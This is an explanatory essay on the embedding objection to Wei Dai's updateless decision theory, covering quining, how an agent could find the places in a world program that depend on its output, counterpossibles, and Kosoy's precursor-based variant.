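# The embedding objection to updateless decision theory: can an agent locate itself?

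## What does updateless decision theory ask an agent to know about itself?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a rule for choosing between options. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed it in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. On the usual account of rational choice, an agent observes its situation, revises its probabilities, and then takes the action that looks best. An agent that follows UDT skips the revision and does what looks best by its prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything.

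The theory grew out of arguments about puzzles in which something in the world predicts what the agent will do. In the best known, Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects you to also take an open box containing $1,000. One-boxers point out that people who take one box tend to leave rich, while two-boxers point out that the contents of the closed box are already fixed. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. A UDT agent takes one box because it treats the prediction and the choice as both depending on the output of its decision procedure.

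To reason like this, an agent has to notice that the prediction depends on its own procedure and not on somebody else's. According to the embedding objection, an agent that is part of the world may be unable to notice this. Dai's original design shows where the difficulty arises.

### Dai's design

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data. It must choose an output string Y, but it can't do this by running S, because the question is what S ought to be.

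Suppose S, on input X, returns Y instead of some other string Z. Then every program that calls S as a subroutine with input X receives Y, and runs differently from there on. If the agent cares how some program P runs, and P calls S somewhere, it can choose the output that makes P run best. (The same goes if P contains a different program that always gives the same answers as S.)

Most of the objection depends on the next step, in which Dai treats the physical universe as a program too, with S embedded in it. A world program contains the agent, and its run represents the history of a possible universe. On receiving X, the agent examines P and must "determine all the instances where it calls S with input X". It then picks the output whose consequences across all those instances it likes best.

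Since the agent may not know which universe it lives in, Dai gives it a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. An execution history is the record of one program's run, and E stands for a whole row of them, one for each program on the list. A utility function U assigns a number to every such row. For each candidate output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over the rows, and it returns the Y with the highest value of

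Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), summed over all E.

UDT doesn't tell the agent to discard the worlds that its input seems to rule out. In ordinary cases this makes no difference, because a world program that never calls S with X, and doesn't otherwise depend on the output, adds the same amount to the score of every Y. Dai checks this with an urn of five red and five white balls, where the agent earns points for accurate predictions. To maximise its average score over all possible orders of drawing, the agent gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and, after one red ball, 4/9 on the second, which are the ordinary Bayesian answers. UDT departs from those answers only when the output matters in a world that the input seems to exclude.

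In Dai's account, P_Y comes from a "mathematical intuition" module, which supplies beliefs about the likely consequences of each output. He acknowledges that he doesn't explain how the module works. The difficulty is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about consequences of one's knowledge that one hasn't had time to compute. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent who knows the exact physics and starting conditions of her universe but can work out only roughly what follows from them. Dai called handling this uncertainty an open problem, and described even his use of expected utility here as a placeholder.

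S is a fixed program that returns one particular string on input X, so the module must also work out what the world would be like if S returned each other string Y. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that such a supposition must change every instance of the decision process together, since otherwise the agent would consider worlds in which identical programs give different answers. They knew of no fully satisfactory way to formalise this kind of supposition.

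McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the design out more pedantically. The module becomes a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the world programs run as E describes if the algorithm returns Y on receiving X. The agent then maximises

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

This is Dai's rule in other notation. The formula has no term for S, so whatever the agent knows about its own code, and about where that code matters, is contained in M. McAllister adds in a footnote that Dai seems to give M complete access to the source code of the world programs, but that the formalism doesn't strictly need this, because M only needs enough information to produce the probabilities. This loosens the requirement but leaves open how M could get that information.

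### From outputs to policies

The version above is now called UDT1. In February 2010 Dai found a case that it handles badly. Omega, the predictor in these thought experiments, copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if the choices differ and nothing if they match. An agent that sees "1" has to work out what its choosing A would imply about the copy that sees "2". If it implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it implies that the other copy chooses B, then A and B look equally good, so the agent may as well choose A. The other copy may as well choose A by the same reasoning, and then both get nothing.

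Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a policy, which is a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation the module now takes a policy f in place of a single input and output, and the agent looks for the policy f* that maximises

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The agent looks at its input X only after choosing f*, and then returns f*(X). In the copying case there are four policies, two of which give different answers to "1" and "2". Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie between those two policies the same way. One copy then answers A, the other answers B, and both collect the reward.

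UDT1.1 requires a much larger search than UDT1. With only two possible outputs and ten possible inputs, the agent has 1,024 policies to compare. Demski and Garrabrant find it strange that an agent should do this larger search at the stage when it knows least. UDT1.1 also requires at least as much self-knowledge as UDT1, because M must now predict how each world would run if the agent followed f at every point where any of its inputs comes up.

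### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's main worked example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle devised by Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on heads. The puzzle is whether to pay once you have seen the coin land heads.

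An agent that updates on what it sees will refuse, since the tails world is gone and paying only costs money. Dai writes the situation as a short program, which comes to this in words:

1. Set the agent's balance to 100.
2. If the coin is heads, run S on the input "heads". If it returns "give $100", subtract 100.
3. If the coin is tails, run Omega's prediction routine on S and the input "heads". If it returns "give $100", add 10,000.

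Let Omega be a perfect predictor, and let utility equal the final balance.

| Output of S on "heads" | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

So the agent pays. Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Dai requires only that paying make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and q the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000p on average and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000q, so paying is better whenever p exceeds q by more than one percentage point.

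In line 2 the world program runs S, and the agent must recognise that code as its own. This is trivial when the code is labelled S, but a world program written out in full would have no label, only a stretch of code among a great deal of other code. Line 3 is harder because the agent makes no decision there. The line runs a different program, Omega's, whose contents Dai leaves out, and the agent has to look inside it and work out how closely the result follows what S would output on heads.

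Suppose the agent fails at this and treats Omega's prediction as a fixed fact. Then p and q are equal in its calculation, so refusing comes out exactly 50 ahead, and the agent refuses. It has applied the rule correctly but averages 100, when it could have averaged 5,050.

### Nesov's reading and Dai's reply

One could try having whoever writes down the problem do this work instead of the agent. Nesov briefly thought in 2010 that this was how the theory worked.

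AlephNeil's post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (19 May 2010) summarised UDT as choosing whatever maximises unconditional expected utility. In the comments, Nesov objected that UDT doesn't search its environment for copies of the agent. He wrote that it accepts a problem statement in which somebody has already marked the agent's locations, and that it would overlook an unmarked copy even if the copy had identical source code. AlephNeil responded with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor examines a program T, which has the same code as S under another name. AlephNeil asked whether UDT would then take both boxes, and whether the mathematical intuition module couldn't at least notice when two programs have the same code.

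Dai replied that he had always meant the agent to know its own source code. The S in his examples stood for that code, a concrete implementation of UDT1, and not for a special symbol meaning "the agent is here". The agent would obtain the code by something like quining, which lets a program contain and use a complete copy of its own text. It was supposed to handle copies, predictions and anything else logically related to it implicitly while working out consequences, without a separate search for copies. Dai added that the way UDT1 did this apparently had problems he didn't know how to solve. Nesov withdrew his reading and agreed with AlephNeil that the mathematical intuition module handles the search for the points from which the agent controls the world.

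Nesov's mistake was easy to make, given how the toy programs are written. If he had been right, the agent would never have had to locate itself, so the embedding objection would have had little force against the theory itself. But Dai intended the agent to locate itself, and he had no worked-out account of how it would do so.

### What "locating oneself" means here

Philosophers usually treat the question of where you are in the world as a question about which one you are, such as which of two exact copies. Neal raises a question of this kind about Newcomb's problem, arguing that near-perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. If an accurate simulation of a mind is itself conscious, you then can't tell whether you are the participant or the simulation. Even causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it brings about and normally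 recommends taking both boxes, then recommends taking one, because your choice may cause the box to be filled.

In Newcomb's problem, a UDT agent takes one box without assigning any probability to being the simulation. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once." For each output its code could return, the agent adds up what would happen everywhere.

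But to add up what happens everywhere its output matters, the agent needs to know where those places are. An instance of the agent is any part of a world program whose behaviour depends logically on what S outputs, whether or not it is a literal copy of S. Omega's prediction routine is therefore an instance. Self-location in UDT means finding all of one's instances. An agent that no longer asks which instance it is relies on this even more, because it has no other way of connecting its choice to the world.

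### The objection

UDT faces an objection about embedding even though, according to an older version of the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* entry, it was meant to solve the problem of treating the agent as part of its world. The entry criticized causal decision theory for having the agent's choice enter the world as if by magic, with no causes behind it. Dai's world programs do include the agent, but they don't specify how things look to the agent from inside the world.

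An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant contrast it with somebody playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can in principle hold the whole game in mind. An embedded agent lacks such clearly defined inputs and outputs. It is smaller than the world, so it can't store a fully detailed model of its surroundings, and it can reason about itself and change itself because it is made of the same material as everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) draws the same contrast for learning systems. A "decoupled" agent treats its own policy as outside the environment, while an embedded one has to predict its own actions along with everything else.

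Compared with this description, Dai's design assumes a lot. It gives the agent a well-defined input X and output Y, whole world programs to inspect, and the text of S. The embedding objection is mainly about self-knowledge and consists of two separate claims.

One objection is that an embedded agent doesn't have its own source code. Dai concedes this for humans in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), which lists it among the theory's open problems. UDT assumes that agents can read their own code and inputs as strings of symbols, which makes the question of how their decisions correlate with other agents' a well-defined mathematical one. Humans can't read their own code and inputs this way.

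The other claim is that an embedded agent couldn't find its instances even if it did have the code. It might have a perfect copy of S and still be unable to tell which parts of the world depend on what S returns.

Neither claim implies the other. An agent of the kind Nesov first had in mind, whose places in the world are already marked, could choose well without seeing its code. An agent that knows all of S may still go wrong on the tails line of the mugging, because Omega's routine might predict it perfectly without containing any of S's code.

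## Can an agent know its own source code, and does it need to?

A program can produce its own complete text by storing instructions for rebuilding it. This technique, called quining, avoids the infinite regress of storing a full copy, which would itself need to contain a copy, and so on. Dai relied on quining when he said that a UDT agent knows S.

### How quining works

Here is a quine in English:

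> Write the following phrase twice, putting quotation marks round the second copy: "Write the following phrase twice, putting quotation marks round the second copy:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with exactly the text they started from. The same words appear twice, once as the instruction and once as the text it acts on. Lecture slides from UC Davis (2013) show a similar sentence beside a short program that works the same way, and conclude that a program can use its own description however its author likes.

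This line of Python, for instance, counts its own characters:

```
d = 'd = %r; me = d %% d; print(len(me))'; me = d % d; print(len(me))
```

The first part stores a template, d, with a gap marked %r. The second part fills the gap with the template itself and names the result "me", which is the full text of the program. The last part prints the length of that text, 69. If you replace the last part with another computation, both in the template and outside it, the program will run that computation on its own text.

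Arbital's *Quine* states the general fact: for any program that performs some operation on a string, there is another program that takes no input and performs the same operation on its own source code. This is roughly the recursion theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For every program f that takes a text p and an input x, there is a program e such that

e(x) = f(e, x).

Let f(p, x) be Dai's search, which takes a program text p and an input x and finds the output Y that makes the world programs run best, supposing that p returns Y. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program S that runs this search on its own text, and S is a UDT agent. The definition therefore isn't circular, and the agent doesn't have to be bigger than itself to hold its own text. Logic doesn't prevent embedded agents from having their source code, though they may lack it for other reasons.

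### Having the text without knowing the output

An agent that has its own source code, S, still doesn't know what S will return. If it tries to find out by running S, the simulated S will reach the same point and start another simulation, because S is the deliberation the agent is already carrying out.

UDT depends on this ignorance. The Alignment Forum entry describes the agent's probabilities about its own output as an important input to its calculation. Suppose an agent facing the counterfactual mugging were already certain that it would refuse. To work out what would happen if S paid, it would have to reason from a premise it believes is false, and there is no agreed way to do that. Dai said he hoped to avoid such questions in a comment on *Identity and quining in UDT*, a LessWrong post that criticises UDT for defining the agent by its code. The post considers an agent that reasons about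 the program that designed it, and Dai worried that an agent with more computing power than its designer could work out what the designer had done.

An agent can use its source code even before it knows what the code will output. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a prisoner's dilemma between Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years; if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If the prisoners are programs, and one discovers that both have the same source code S and the same input, it can rule out the outcomes in which they act differently, even though it can't yet tell whether S confesses. A commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT* similarly argued that an agent can't predict its action before taking it, but can infer that its copies compute the same function.

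### Whose text is it?

In the 2010 discussion of AlephNeil's post, a commenter asked how an agent that knows its code by quining could tell that the code is its own.

Suppose somebody changes the ending of the Python line's stored template to `print(len(me)+1)` and leaves everything else alone. The program is now 71 characters long, but it rebuilds a text of 73 characters, ending in an instruction that the program doesn't run, and prints 73. It cannot detect the error because the template is its only information about itself.

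The commenter then stated the problem more exactly: the agent should answer "yes" if the stored text is its real code, and "no" if somebody swaps the text but leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. This seemed impossible unless the agent had an outside "reader oracle" that could read its code back to it. Someone replied in the thread that you have to assume something about the agent, because no technique will help if it is a trivial program that always says "yes".

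I think this limit is real for an AI but not very damaging, since its builders can check the text from outside and the AI itself may have something like a reader. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski considers agents that can access and modify their own source code or neural weights, partly because powerful AI systems may be able to do this and partly as a precaution. For a neural network, S would have to include the weights, since they largely determine its output. An AI that reads its own files can misread them or find an old version, but any observation carries this kind of risk, and good evidence about one's code may be enough to act on.

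People have no file containing their own source code to read. One commenter in the 2010 thread thought quining might be "just a stopgap solution", even for AIs, and wanted a way to get from the outside description of a mathematical object to what being that object feels like. "Me choosing A" would then mean that every object with my experiences and memories chooses A.

But experiences don't determine behaviour. Another commenter imagined sharing all of Bob's experiences and memories but having a "rootkit", or hidden software, that would make the commenter defect where Bob would cooperate. The commenter suggested looking at the line of reasoning that leads to the defection, and asking whether it would occur to Bob and convince him. But this treats the line of reasoning as a small agent and, as somebody pointed out, assumes that this agent knows itself perfectly. A commenter in a separate discussion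 noted that we would also seem to need a theory of consciousness to write down the class of objects with given sensations and memories.

Shared experience can't replace source code exactly, but it might still be a useful guide where hidden differences are rare. One participant in the 2010 thread guessed that a very simple idea of "you", perhaps built in by evolution, is enough to recognise yourself as long as nothing strange happens in the worlds you care about. You would need the exact specification in a world full of near-copies.

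### The sixth problem on Dai's list

The sixth of the seven open problems that Dai listed in September 2023 concerns humans. People can't read their own code and inputs as strings of symbols, so he asks how they are supposed to reason about the logical correlations between their decisions and other agents'.

Even a person who somehow obtained a printout of their own code would still have to supply its input X, the string holding all their memories and sensory data, before they could ask what the code returns on it.

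Dai wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found definitive solutions to any of the seven problems. His November 2025 post *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists the issues he has tried to make clearer to other people, including decision theory and UDT. It doesn't mention source code, so I see no sign that he has changed his mind.

### Following a procedure that has its own code

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, doesn't think ignorance of one's own code is really an issue. Her answer concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of agents that are part of the physical world, but it also applies to UDT. The answer depends on whether we use the theory to give advice or to describe agents.

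If the theory gives advice, it can advise a person to follow a procedure that obtains its own source code by quining, so the person doesn't need to know theirs. Kosoy describes this as creating an ideal agent inside yourself, with your own prior and utility function. If the theory describes agents, only the observer needs the agent's code. Someone with a full specification of a person could measure how well that person's behaviour fits the theory, even if the person didn't know their own code.

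I think Kosoy is right about description, but someone else's description doesn't help a person who has to decide. The advice is more useful, although it assumes the person will follow the procedure.

Suppose that someone facing the counterfactual mugging works through such a procedure on paper and gets the answer "pay", but then pays only with probability r. Omega predicts what the person will do, not what the paper says. Their average balance is 100 + 4,950r, so "pay" is still the right answer for any r above zero, but a procedure that assumes the person will follow its answer gives an average of 5,050 whatever r is.

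In other cases, assuming that an agent will follow through can lead to bad advice. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if you finish it, −50 if you give up halfway, and 0 if you never start. A procedure that assumes you will finish recommends the plan. But if your probability of finishing once you start is r, starting is worth 150r − 50, so you shouldn't start if r is less than one in three.

The procedure could allow for this by including r in its calculation. But its code doesn't determine how reliably the person obeys it, so the person has to supply an estimate of r, perhaps as part of the prior they give the procedure. People can make this estimate without knowing their source code, because they know from experience how often they do what they have concluded they should do. Kosoy's answer therefore holds in a weaker form, in which the person needs a rough model of how their conduct depends on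 the procedure.

The procedure can't help Twinky decide whether to adopt it. If she adopts it, her clone probably does too, and that correlation may matter a great deal. But she makes this choice before the procedure is running, as an ordinary person with no code to consult.

Kosoy notes that quines aren't unique, so her theory can give more than one recommendation for the same problem. She thinks this may be an advantage, because one version may do well on a problem where another loses to causal decision theory. But a person who wants advice would still have to pick a version.

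### Rough knowledge of oneself

In reply to Dai's 2023 list, Kosoy also suggested that people may have something like unconscious access to their source code, through an intuitive sense of what kind of mind counts as "you", and that a version of her theory might allow an agent to be uncertain about its own code. Both suggestions depend on how a separate difficulty in her theory turns out. Dai still called most of his problems wide open. Kosoy agreed that they were open, but thought that later work supported the intuition behind UDT.

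The appeal to intuition is not enough by itself. Somebody in another LessWrong discussion asked whether an agent could recognise itself from incomplete self-knowledge, and was told that this would be good but nobody knew how to do it mathematically. Evolution has given people intuitions that approximate it, but they are probably not correct in general.

Uncertainty about one's code seems more promising to me, because many decisions don't require much precision. Suppose Twinky gives probability c to her clone's choice matching hers, and otherwise expects the clone to confess. Confessing then gets her five years in prison either way. Staying silent gets her one year if the choices match and ten if they don't, or 10 − 9c years on average. Silence is better whenever c is above 5/9, about 56%. She can form an opinion on whether c is above that threshold without seeing her own code.

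She might base her opinion on shared origins. One commenter on Dai's list thought that people already judge such correlations this way. They tell each other to vote because democracy would fail if nobody did, or not to drop a plastic bottle because we would live in rubbish if everybody did. On this view, source code is a special case of evidence about correlation. A printout is useful because you know how it is connected to the agent, and a shared upbringing can also be informative, though less so.

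I find this persuasive as an account of what evidence people have. The examples are weaker, since "what if everyone did that?" is also a moral argument, and it works even if your neighbour's decision to vote has nothing to do with yours. The commenter compared the reasoning to rule utilitarianism, which judges actions by the rules they fall under. People may talk this way without estimating c well. Twinky shares origins to some degree with an ordinary stranger as well as with her clone, and she needs a way to tell that the clone is above 56% and the stranger perhaps isn't.

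Although rough knowledge is often enough, people stipulated a perfect copy of S partly for convenience. A commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT* explained that quining lets people study decision theories with the logic of provability, which has efficient tools for working out what agents do. The commenter called this "a good lamppost under which we can search for keys".

### Being certain of one's own decision theory

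Schwarz raises a related complaint about functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An FDT agent asks, for each option, what would happen if FDT recommended it. Schwarz points out that Yudkowsky and Soares make the agent certain that she follows FDT, and hold this fixed in every scenario she considers. He guesses that they have a reason, but they don't give one.

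This certainty has odd consequences. In one of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children. Because he is sure that he and his father follow the same theory, he reasons as though his own decision determined his father's.

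Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This could be true, because some possible agents do choose A, whether or not they follow FDT. But the supposition that FDT returns something it doesn't in fact return is mathematically false, and by the usual rules of proof anything follows from a falsehood. Schwarz doesn't endorse FDT, though. He thinks you should pay a blackmailer a dollar to avoid ruin, for example, and calls FDT's advice in such cases insane.

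Still, his supposition suits people better than Dai's does, since you don't need to see your source code to suppose that you are the kind of person who pays. It also fits cases where a predictor studies what kind of person you are. It helps less with Twinky, who can infer nothing about her clone from being the kind of agent who stays silent unless she already thinks that the two of them are of the same kind. The source code was supposed to provide that judgment.

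## Can an agent find the places in the world that depend on its choice?

An agent with a perfect copy of its code S still has to work out which parts of the world depend on what S returns. A small example shows how it could do this. The agent can receive any of ten inputs, numbered 0 to 9, and has just received 3. It must answer "pay" or "refuse". The world program W keeps a score, which is the agent's utility, and starts it at zero:

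1. Run S on input 3. If it returns "pay", subtract 3.
2. Run T on input 3. If it returns "pay", add 10.

T is S with the variables renamed and the steps reordered, and it gives the same answer as S on every input. An agent that looks only for its own text finds line 1, concludes that paying loses 3 points, and refuses. T then refuses too, and the score is 0. If the agent had noticed that T always agrees with S, it would have paid and scored 7.

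### Finding T by proof

A proof-based agent can notice this. Demski and Garrabrant describe simple agents of this kind, which know their own code and the universe's, and search for proofs about what follows from each action. Here the agent looks for proofs of statements of the form

if S(3) = a, then W = u.

It can find them in three steps:

1. Compare the code of S and T, and prove that T(3) = S(3) without running either of them.
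2. Suppose that S(3) is "pay". Line 1 subtracts 3 and, by step 1, line 2 adds 10, so W = 7.
3. Suppose that S(3) is "refuse". Neither line changes the score, so W = 0.

The agent therefore pays. It doesn't need a label in the world to locate itself, which fits Dai's clarification that S stands for the agent's actual code. The text of S doesn't have to appear in W. If line 1 ran a rewritten version of S, the agent would also need to prove that the two give the same output, but the rest of the argument would be the same.

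Soares and Fallenstein discuss proof search as one of two attempts to formalise decisions for embedded agents. The method has trouble with misleading proofs about actions the agent does not take. It also has an unavoidable limit, because no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program is equivalent to S.

If a program could test whether any given program is equivalent to S, we could use it to determine whether any program H finishes. We would write a new program that first runs H and then, if H finishes, returns whatever S returns. This new program is equivalent to S exactly when H finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether any given program finishes, so no general test for equivalence to S can exist.

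This doesn't stop the agent from succeeding in ordinary cases. People who rewrite a program usually leave a structure that a proof can follow, and the agent only needs to prove that S and T agree on the inputs that matter. But it can't check this by running both programs, since running S would restart its own deliberation. It needs a proof short enough to find, and someone who scrambles T's code thoroughly could make the proof too long for that.

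### Programs that agree most of the time

Suppose we add a third line to W that runs R on input 3 and subtracts 8 if R returns "pay". R gives the same output as S on nine of the ten inputs, which could happen for quite different reasons.

| How R works | Score if S pays | Score if S refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays; S happens to pay on nine inputs | −1 | −8 | Pay |
| Runs S, but reverses the answer on input 7 | −1 | 0 | Refuse |
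| Runs S, but reverses the answer on input 3 | 7 | −8 | Pay |

The rate of agreement can't measure dependence, because it is the same in every row. An R that always pays doesn't depend on S at all. An R that reverses S's answer on input 3 differs from S exactly where the agent is choosing, yet S controls it completely.

The agent needs to know how R's answer would change with its own. Let p be the probability that R pays if S pays, and q the probability that R pays if S refuses. Paying is better whenever p − q is below 7/8. But S returns only one answer, so either p or q assumes something logically impossible, and we still have no satisfactory theory of such suppositions. Philosophers call them counterpossibles, and Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that functional decision theory needs a theory of them too.

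Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that exact copies are entirely under your "logical control", and that this control falls off sharply as the correlation weakens. They don't know how this would work. Oesterheld (2017), in *Naturalized induction*, points out that, in general, a single number can't express the dependence between two random variables.

Oesterheld also gives an example in which the right choice depends on whether another agent counts as an instance of you. You and a similar agent each have a button. Yours creates 1 unit of utility, and hers destroys 50. If she counts as an instance of you, you shouldn't press. If she doesn't, you should press, according to causal decision theory. UDT can replace this yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. If your pressing raises the probability that she presses by d, it creates 1 unit and destroys an expected 50d, so you should press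 only if d is below 0.02. You can apply this rule without knowing d exactly, but you need to know what it means for your pressing to raise that probability.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that most predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor might know only where the agent comes from, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take two. Its prediction would be the same whatever the algorithm returned, so it isn't an instance of the agent, and UDT takes both boxes. Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders could accept this result. MacAskill thinks they would then lose much of the original motivation, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

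MacAskill also finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could turn a mere correlation into a prediction, and so reverse the right choice. This is less of a problem if dependence comes in degrees. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better if it raises the probability of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Close to that threshold, the two options are almost equally good, so the change in advice makes little difference. But this reply also assumes that someone can say how to calculate the degree of dependence.

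### A world too big to run

In these examples the agent could read all of W, but an embedded agent is too small to read all of its own world. Quining doesn't solve this problem, because it only gives the agent a short text that determines its behaviour. A full simulation of the world would also have to reproduce every step the agent takes while running that text, including the steps of the simulation itself.

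The agent can avoid some of this work by using proofs. If W had a billion more lines about distant stars, the agent could skip them, provided it could prove that they never affect the score. In practice, it would also use coarser models that describe things like tables and chairs. But suppose that line 2 of W describes a shop whose computer runs T to set its prices. A model in which the shop sets prices at random might get the average price right, but the agent couldn't find T in it because the model would no longer contain T.

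Learning from observation may not fix this. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian learner can predict nearly as well as the best of its hypotheses even when all of them are false. But in that case it may never settle on one, and it may get the causal structure wrong. Such an agent could predict the shop's prices quite well without knowing that they depend on its choice.

Demski and Garrabrant also argue that UDT only makes sense if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A realistic agent has to think of new possibilities over time. If it first learns next year that a certain kind of predictor can exist, none of the worlds it originally considered contained one.

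### What does a physical process compute?

A physical universe has no lines of code that run S or T. The mathematical theory of computation also gives no method for finding where S or T runs, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes, the theory doesn't cover how abstract computations relate to physical systems.

MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about where an agent's algorithm is running. His example is an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that behaves identically, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two run different algorithms if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same algorithm if it means the opposite abroad. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is right, and so no fact about whether a predictor is running your algorithm.

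Anything that passes through four different states has produced the sequence 1010 if you label its first and third states "1" and the others "0", or 1100 if you label the first two "1" instead. MacAskill worries that if we allow mappings this freely, some part of the US economy might happen to match your decision algorithm. Supposing that you chose differently would then mean supposing a different economy.

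The calculators are less of a problem for UDT than they seem. One commenter on the critique pointed out that if 2 + 2 equaled 5 tomorrow, the first calculator would show 5 and the second −5. Both displays depend on the same sum, whatever the minus sign means. UDT requires only that one process depend logically on the output of the other, not that both run the same algorithm. Oesterheld notes that two sorting methods can give identical results by very different steps, which might matter if you wanted to know whether they had the same experiences. The difference in steps doesn't matter to an agent that only wants to know what its output affects.

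Defenders of UDT have used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple fixed rules, to make this point. Suppose a simple starting pattern eventually produces, through natural selection, a structure logically equivalent to the agent's code. Defenders hold that UDT already covers this agent, and Dai's probabilistic version doesn't need the equivalence to be exact. The agent asks how the grid would turn out if S returned each possible answer. This is a question about the rules and the starting pattern, so no one has to specify which cells are the agent.

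This reply answers the claim that self-location depends on an arbitrary choice of notation. It doesn't supply a method for self-location, because we still have to specify what else changes when we suppose that S returns something different. MacAskill anticipates this reply and thinks that any account of logical dependence will face the same indeterminacy. He overstates his case about the calculators, but his economy example is harder to dismiss without a theory of counterpossibles.

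### The anti-Newcomb problem

In *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015), Kosoy raised a different objection, that an agent can go wrong by looking for its code at all.

In her anti-Newcomb problem, Omega fills the boxes by the usual rule, but it simulates a UDT agent in the player's place instead of the actual player. A UDT player can't distinguish this from the ordinary problem, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A player who follows causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because the simulated UDT agent took one box and the closed box is therefore full. A UDT agent that expected this problem would choose to rewrite itself as a different kind of agent.

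Kosoy argued that source code is too little information to define who an agent is. If you build an AI and put it in a robot, you know where it is, so there seems to be no reason to let it think of itself as something else that happens to have the same code.

She proposed to define the agent by its origin. The precursor is the program, or programmer, that produces the agent, and the agent is its successor. Write Q for the precursor and Q() for the program it outputs. Ordinary UDT chooses the policy f with the highest

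expected W, given that S(j) = f(j) for every input j.

Kosoy's first alternative chooses the f with the highest

expected W, given that Q()(j) = f(j) for every input j.

The agent now asks what would happen if its precursor had built something that behaves like f. It no longer needs quining, but it might work out that Q() reasons by this same formula. If Omega is simulating an agent that uses the formula, the unwanted correlation comes back. So Kosoy had the successor suppose that Q outputs a bare table of answers, which can't share anyone's reasoning:

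expected W, given that Q() = table(f).

A table for inputs only 100 bits long would have about 10³⁰ rows. Her next version therefore replaces the table with a program π:

expected W, given that Q() = π.

The best π might itself be a program that uses this formula, and the search could then go on forever. To prevent this, she gave the successor a fixed time to search and left the rest for running π.

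### Objections to the precursor

Several readers replied that Omega can single out any algorithm for punishment. One imagined a world in which a proton beam destroys a particular algorithm as soon as it starts running. Kosoy answered that no theory could cope with this, because the punishment depends on which algorithm is running, not on what it decides. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the player's payoff depends only on its choice.

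But Kosoy granted that one version of the objection does depend on choices. Omega could simulate the correct decision theory and penalise any player who makes the same choice. Kosoy proposed that the correct theory choose at random, so that no player could do better than it. Omega might penalise the pattern of random choices instead, and in the hardest case she needed random bits that all the agent's copies share but Omega can't see. A critic said that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy replied that she only wanted a theory that does best on as wide a natural class of problems as possible, and that this class would still include Newcomb's problem.

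The dispute was sharper over an anti-Newcomb problem in which Omega simulates the correct theory. Kosoy expected that theory to take both boxes and get $1,000. A commenter objected that it could get $1,000,000 by taking one box, since its choice determines what the simulation does. Kosoy argued from the precursor's position that if the correct theory takes both boxes, the precursor can't change that, so the closed box is empty and building a one-boxer gains nothing. This argument is coherent, but it assumes that the theory two-boxes, which the commenter disputed.

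Another objection was that agents who define themselves by origin would stop cooperating with their copies. Kosoy replied that two agents with symmetric precursors would still cooperate, because assuming a given output for one precursor also determines the other's. Cooperation would fail only where the other copy has no logical connection with the precursor's decision, and she thought cooperating in that case wasn't rational.

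Dai applied Kosoy's proposal to a case where an AI built by humans meets an alien AI in space. Each must decide whether to build up arms, with payoffs like those of the prisoner's dilemma. Under the proposal, the human-built AI should consider how closely its designers' choices correlate with those of the alien AI's designers. Dai thought this made sense, provided that somebody could deal with his worry about a successor that simulates its precursor.

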